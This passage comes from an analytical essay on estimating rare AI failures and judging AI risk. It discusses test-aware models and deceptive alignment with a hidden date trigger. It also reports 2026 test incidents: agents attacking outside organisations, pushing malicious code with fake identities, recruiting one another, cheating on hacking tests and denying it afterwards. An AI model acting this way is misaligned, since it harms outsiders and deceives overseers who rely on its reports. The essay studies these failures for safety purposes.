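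For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests had at least one flagged answer, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. If the judge was equally accurate on the other models, false alarms explain little of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy may have differed, though, since models phrase refusals differently and some refusals might be easier to mistake for help.

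A false-alarm rate of one in 50,000 would still be too high for very rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million answers, about 20 of every 21 flagged answers would be harmless. People can correct this error fairly easily by reading the flagged answers. The harmful answers the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are hidden among a huge number of harmless ones. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

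Jones and colleagues looked for fixed sentences and key terms instead of using a judge. But a refusal may mention a key term, and a harmful answer may leave it out.

### Two kinds of dangerous query

Extrapolating a trend from test results assumes that the most dangerous queries after deployment are more extreme versions of the most dangerous ones in the test. Sornette's concept of dragon-kings is a reason to doubt this assumption, since he thinks the largest market crashes have causes that ordinary losses don't share.

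Something similar could easily happen with a language model. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in a language that the safety training barely covered, and such queries succeed half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line in the worked example predicts 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries. But those 10,000 queries have a 63% chance of including at least one in the neglected language, in which case the true figure is 0.5.

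Jones and colleagues found that many, but not all, of their plots were close to straight at the top. This is harder to judge from a small test. In a test of 100 queries, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which may not be far enough into the tail for the theory to apply. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* proposes a different line to extrapolate. It measures how often modified versions of a model fail, where failures are common, and extrapolates to the original. The post acknowledges that this relation, too, is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

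Developers can look for a second kind of dangerous query directly, by searching for prompts that cause failures or by training the model to fail. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can turn up failures too rare to happen in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A search also doesn't measure how common a failure is, but it could have found the neglected language in the example, which fitting a curve to the other queries could not.

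### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Williams and colleagues write that models can generally recognise safety tests as tests. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its measured elicitation probabilities will be too low for every test query, and so will the fitted line.

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. The Decoder makes the stronger claim that the model doesn't realise it is being tested, but this would be difficult to establish for every conversation. The method also keeps everything before the replaced response unchanged, so it can't fully show how users would react to the new model or how a long conversation would develop.

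*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, presents this kind of problem as a main reason for the research. ARC is interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while that serves some other goal. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every query in a test set from 2026 could then have an elicitation probability near zero, and the highest scores would not indicate how the model behaves later. A tester who thought of this trigger could write the later date into the queries, but the trigger could be almost anything.

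Hilton thinks examining a model's internals is more promising here than studying its answers, because the mechanism for the later behaviour must already be in the model. Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, have tested methods that estimate probabilities from activations, but so far only on models with one to four layers and only for the choice of a single token.

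## What experience with AI so far says about its risks

Hundreds of millions of people use language models, and by December 2026 no AI system had caused a catastrophe. But in July 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) attacked real organisations during tests and tried to deceive real people.

People draw very different conclusions from this record. Some think the mostly good behaviour of current models is a reason to trust slightly more capable ones. Others think weak systems under close supervision provide little evidence about powerful ones. Some expect the arrival of AI that matches people at most intellectual work to be a black swan, and others think nobody can estimate such risks well enough to guide policy. How far the record supports any of these views depends on where its cases came from.

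### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models, partly by having them attack simulated computer networks. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

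Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |

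The 8% is an average over models that behaved very differently. It would probably have been higher if AISI had used Mythos 5 in a larger share of the runs.

The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no legitimate solution. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed several systems as off limits but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

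The runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. It left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's decision may therefore account for several of the ten runs, which makes the true uncertainty wider than 4% to 14%.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

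Two weeks earlier, agents in one of OpenAI's tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a shared board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Treating each agent as an independent trial gives an estimate of 58% for the share that joined, with a 95% interval of 56% to 61%. That interval is far too narrow because the agents were not independent. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. These agents could also read one another's messages.

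Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a correlation ρ. It is 0 if one agent's behaviour gives no information about another's, and 1 if they all behave alike. A group of n agents then provides only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, 1,200 agents are worth about 92. With ρ = 0.1 they are worth about 10, and with ρ = 0.5 only two. Adding more agents barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

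Even a perfect estimate of the 58% would describe only how agents behaved in this one test. For estimating how often such tests end in an attack, the 700 agents together count as one observation, and we would also need to know how many similar tests ended without an attack.

Dependence also changes the pattern of failures. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, for an average of one failure a day. If the agents fail independently, the company will see failures on most days and will almost never see 20 in one day. If they all fail in response to the same trigger, it will usually see no failures for years, and then all 1,000 will fail on the same day. The shared fault has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100 days, whereas independent faults with the same average rate would almost certainly appear in the first week or two.

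### Rates that did not carry over

AISI later tested for similar behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people's systems rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

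If each model had 48 runs, which would fit both percentages, the 95% intervals would be about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Anyone who expected Astra to behave like Sol would have underestimated Astra's rate by a factor of more than four.

OpenAI's own test ranks the two models, Sol and Astra, the other way round. The company built it after the Hugging Face attack to measure whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In Astra's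 system card, the document describing its safety tests, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

Socket, a software security company, objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut this picture, though OpenAI described such findings in the system card.

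Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer that studies one incident may remove the behaviour behind it and leave others in place. Similarly, after engineers fix every known cause of accidents, later accidents have new causes. AISI says that a full assessment requires spotting failures that earlier models never showed, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

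The percentages also don't show how the models' behaviour differed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. All three models may have behaved differently if they noticed that the environment was a simulation.

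Capabilities can change even more abruptly than behaviour. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. In December 2026 AISI announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could finish and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol had failed every time.

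Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a configuration error let the models start with better access than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that these models could break into a typical well-defended company. Still, it shows that even the people who designed the test can infer little about the next model from one model's record of failures.

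### What gets into the record

Dramatic incidents are the most likely to become known. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's frontier red team calling the Hugging Face attack "the first true AI safety incident". Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered further cases from two outside testers, including AISI.

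This run of disclosures may mean that models suddenly became more dangerous, or that people had begun to look for such behaviour. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, and any cases it finds will add to the count even though the behaviour happened earlier. The number of incidents reported per month is therefore a poor measure of how often they occur.

Counts based on the news may also rise simply because more articles are written. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), records only the launch of a model, and was included because a news article described the model's hacking abilities. Such a monitor can still help people follow public concern.

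Other cases are never recorded. AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The behaviour had started on 25 July. No monitoring designed for the test was running, so an agent with less conspicuous activity might never have been noticed.

Less dramatic misbehaviour is also easier to miss. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. According to Axios, the models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. An evaluator who relied on the models' own accounts would have underestimated how often they cheated.

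These two errors can occur together. If people notice most attacks on outsiders but few minor shortcuts, they will greatly overestimate how serious the typical episode was and greatly underestimate how many episodes there were. None of these lists includes the far larger number of tasks in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a rate from them alone.

### A trial that found no significant difference

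Reassuring results need the same care. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported a randomised trial of whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology. Of the 77 people who could use the models, 4 completed all the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to show whether the models had an effect. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with models that cut the success rate by nearly four fifths and with models that almost tripled it. If the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about one time in four.

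The trial is still useful evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase. The group with the models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, which suggests a modest benefit, although none of those differences was significant either. The participants used models that are now several generations old, so the result doesn't establish how much a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

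### Trust in small steps

The case for optimism begins with how well current models follow instructions. The online essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points to research in which models that learned to follow instructions on a narrow type of task, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in other languages and in programming, which the training had not covered.

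The essay then imagines agents that developers can trust with research tasks that would take a person a year. Those agents help build and check a successor for two-year tasks, which helps with the next, and so on. No system has to supervise one vastly more capable than itself. As the systems' work becomes harder for people to check, the systems also put more labour into checking it. This divides the enormous distribution shift from today's assistants to superhuman AI into a series of small ones.

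Some evidence suggests that safeguards improve from one generation of models to the next. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* covers a December 2025 AISI report on tests for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting around a model's safety rules on almost any request. The time AISI's testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours.

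Risk accumulates over many steps, even if each step is small. If each handover to a new generation has a 95% chance of preserving good behaviour, the chance that 20 handovers in a row all preserve it is 36%. Raising that to 90% would require each handover to succeed about 99.5% of the time. The essay's defenders could fairly answer that these are not independent trials, since people can repair a fault at one step before taking the next, although they can only repair faults they notice.

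AISI's experience is probably the best argument against relying on this. The same December report said that none of the models AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. With earlier models, AISI had judged open internet access during tests an acceptable risk, and it hadn't seen a clear need to tell agents not to deceive real people. It now admits that it didn't revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved. AISI's job is to look for dangerous behaviour, yet it extended its trust to more capable models because earlier ones had a good record, and this went wrong.

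Nobody came to harm in the July incident, and AISI has since changed its procedures, which is how learning by small steps should work. But AISI also writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

Commenters on the essay also object that its first step, an agent that developers can trust with a year of research, already assumes most of what the argument requires. A second program can check whether a model altered the tests to cheat on a coding task. It is much harder to check whether a model's advice on training its successor will make that successor safer or just better at avoiding oversight. The essay acknowledges that early agents might scheme against their developers, but argues that there is no reason to be confident that they will.

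### Weak systems under close supervision

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the essay answers, think that the good behaviour of current systems counts for very little. In the essay's summary, they argue that developers train AI agents on tasks that people can easily grade and in situations where the agents can't cause a disaster. Much more powerful systems will have options that were never available in training, such as using military technology to overthrow governments, so nobody will have observed what they do when they have a chance to seize power.

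The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that this figure would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about.

Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much evidence a good record could provide. Suppose each generation of supervised models has a 95% chance of behaving well if good behaviour will last as AI becomes powerful, and an 80% chance if it won't. Five well-behaved generations would raise the probability that it lasts from 50% to about 70%. But if the danger comes from models that behave well because they are weak, the two chances are almost equal and the record barely changes the probability, as with the turkey's 1,000 meals. Counting millions of conversations instead of five generations wouldn't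 help much, since the conversations come from a few models.

However, unrepresentative evidence is a problem for pessimists too. If the politeness of 2026 models is weak evidence about superhuman AI, so is Mythos 5's attempt to deceive a programmer. A single confirmed case, like the first hot Jupiter, is enough to show that something is possible, and AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". But the incident can't show how common such behaviour will be in later systems.

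The argument also can't justify much confidence by itself. The essay attributes to Yudkowsky the view that an AI takeover is more than 98% likely. If the record is uninformative, people should return to their priors, so a figure that high has to come from a theory of what powerful systems will want. Part of that theory is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having children, but they now use contraception. The essay argues in response that most people still want children, so the goal survived the change in conditions fairly well.

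A commenter defends high confidence with the example of the last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone who hasn't worked it out might give each digit a 10% chance, but the last digit must be 0 because 10 is one of the numbers being multiplied. The example shows that a person can be nearly certain without a sample. It is less helpful for AI, where the commenter concedes that the reasoning is not as clear. Whether a trained system will pursue goals that conflict with its instructions is partly an empirical question, and people who have read the same arguments still disagree about it.

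### AGI as a black swan

Another view applies Taleb's idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. On this view, AGI's arrival may be an extreme event that past trends do not reveal, with effects that outweigh those of all earlier AI.

Experts have sometimes missed a breakthrough that was about to happen. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that people would not fly for 50 years, and he and his brother flew two years later. Detailed scenarios cannot replace a forecast, because every added detail makes a scenario less probable. Even a convincing scenario has only a 17% chance if it needs five separate things to happen and each has a 70% chance given the ones before.

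But people remember these predictions because they failed so badly. Experts have also erred in the other direction. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A fair test of expert predictions would need a list of all the breakthroughs that experts called distant or imminent, including the ones that never came.

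AGI also fits Taleb's definition poorly. He requires a black swan to lie outside regular expectations, but several large companies have made AGI their stated goal. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered a question about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and their combined forecast was 96%. The question defines intelligence by performance in certain exams, so the forecast doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, but it does show that many people expect something like it. AGI could still be a black swan for someone who has never thought about it, and its arrival date could surprise everyone.

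The view is more useful when applied to the consequences of AI. AISI had just published a study of cheating, so it knew that agents might exceed their instructions, but it writes that it did not anticipate the extent and severity of what happened in July. Most evaluators probably hadn't considered that agents in separate runs would recruit one another, either. An organisation can allow for such surprises without identifying them in advance, for example by limiting what any agent can access.

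### Whether anyone can put a number on it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024, that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and think all three fail here:

- **From past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers. Extinctions of animals and industrial revolutions are too unlike AI to serve the same purpose.
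- **From a theory.** For asteroids, astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts, and physics connects them to large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.
- **From judgement.** Experts can simply state how likely they think something is, but the answers vary enormously.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. Participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

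Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't show which forecasters to believe. They imagine a forecaster F, who always knows the true probability of an event, and G, who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. G could therefore overestimate some risks by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better than G on a standard measure. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias in practice.

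That conclusion depends on how they set up the contest. F and G forecast different events, so luck in which events each of them gets swamps the small difference in skill, and only one event in 100 is rare enough for their answers to differ. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough. If all of those events had true probabilities below 1%, again spread evenly, G would lose by about 0.0025 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number of questions required would then be roughly

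(1.645 × 0.05/0.0025)² ≈ 1,100.

A contest with 1,100 questions about rare events would be hard to organise but possible. It would still not show who is right about AI, because someone who can forecast rare floods and bankruptcies may have no special insight into superhuman machines. So the point about the lack of similar cases still holds, and the rest of the argument mostly depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor mention possible biases in the other direction but set them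 aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog that published the essay, Aryeh Englander asks whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. Their position is more consistent if they are arguing about legitimacy, and claiming that a government should not impose large sacrifices on people for reasons it can't demonstrate. Taleb and colleagues' precautionary rule would instead place the burden of proof on developers, and forecasting can't show which of these two principles is right.

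Governments can't avoid judging how risky AI is by refusing to give a probability. A government that leaves AI development alone is acting as if the risk is fairly low or the available restrictions wouldn't help. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk and that expert opinion may be the best available, but he recommends that analysts also use ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

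### What each view recommends

Yudkowsky and Soares's institute wants to halt the development of more powerful AI for decades. The essay that responds to them proposes continuing development and using each generation of AI to check the next, perhaps with a pause of about a year while AI systems work on safety research. People who expect a black swan generally follow Taleb and prepare for a wide range of outcomes instead of trying to predict one. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Englander adds that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

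Gradual deployment could appeal to everyone except those who want a halt. Developers first release a model to a few users or with restricted abilities, and extend access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once and it handles a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day. A trial of 30,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of revealing the fault and would produce about three failures on average.

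A trial without failures is much less reassuring when the next stage is far larger. By Laplace's rule, the chance of no failures in a stage ten times as large as all previous use is only about 9%. Gradual deployment therefore doesn't prevent unexpected failures, though it can limit the harm from the first one.

A staged release works only if people notice failures before they extend access. OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited number of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. A stage of a few days can reveal frequent, obvious faults, but not one that takes a month to notice. AISI took three days to notice an agent attacking outsiders from AISI's own machines. A small trial also doesn't reveal faults that depend on scale or opportunity, such as a trigger that activates every copy on the same date or a model that misbehaves only once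 it has real power.

Limits on release also can't prevent harm that happens before release. The attacks on Hugging Face and on the software project both took place during tests, with no ordinary user involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* accepts that a model with such hacking abilities needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment, against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. AISI now plans to restrict internet access in its tests and to monitor agents while they work. It also recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may exceed its instructions, so that safety doesn't depend on the model staying within them.

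Several of these measures make sense under almost any estimate of the risk. A human reviewer stopped the malicious code in July, and careful review also stops human attackers, so it is worth doing even if AI turns out to be fairly harmless. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and, according to Engadget, to treat any analysis of hacking risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.
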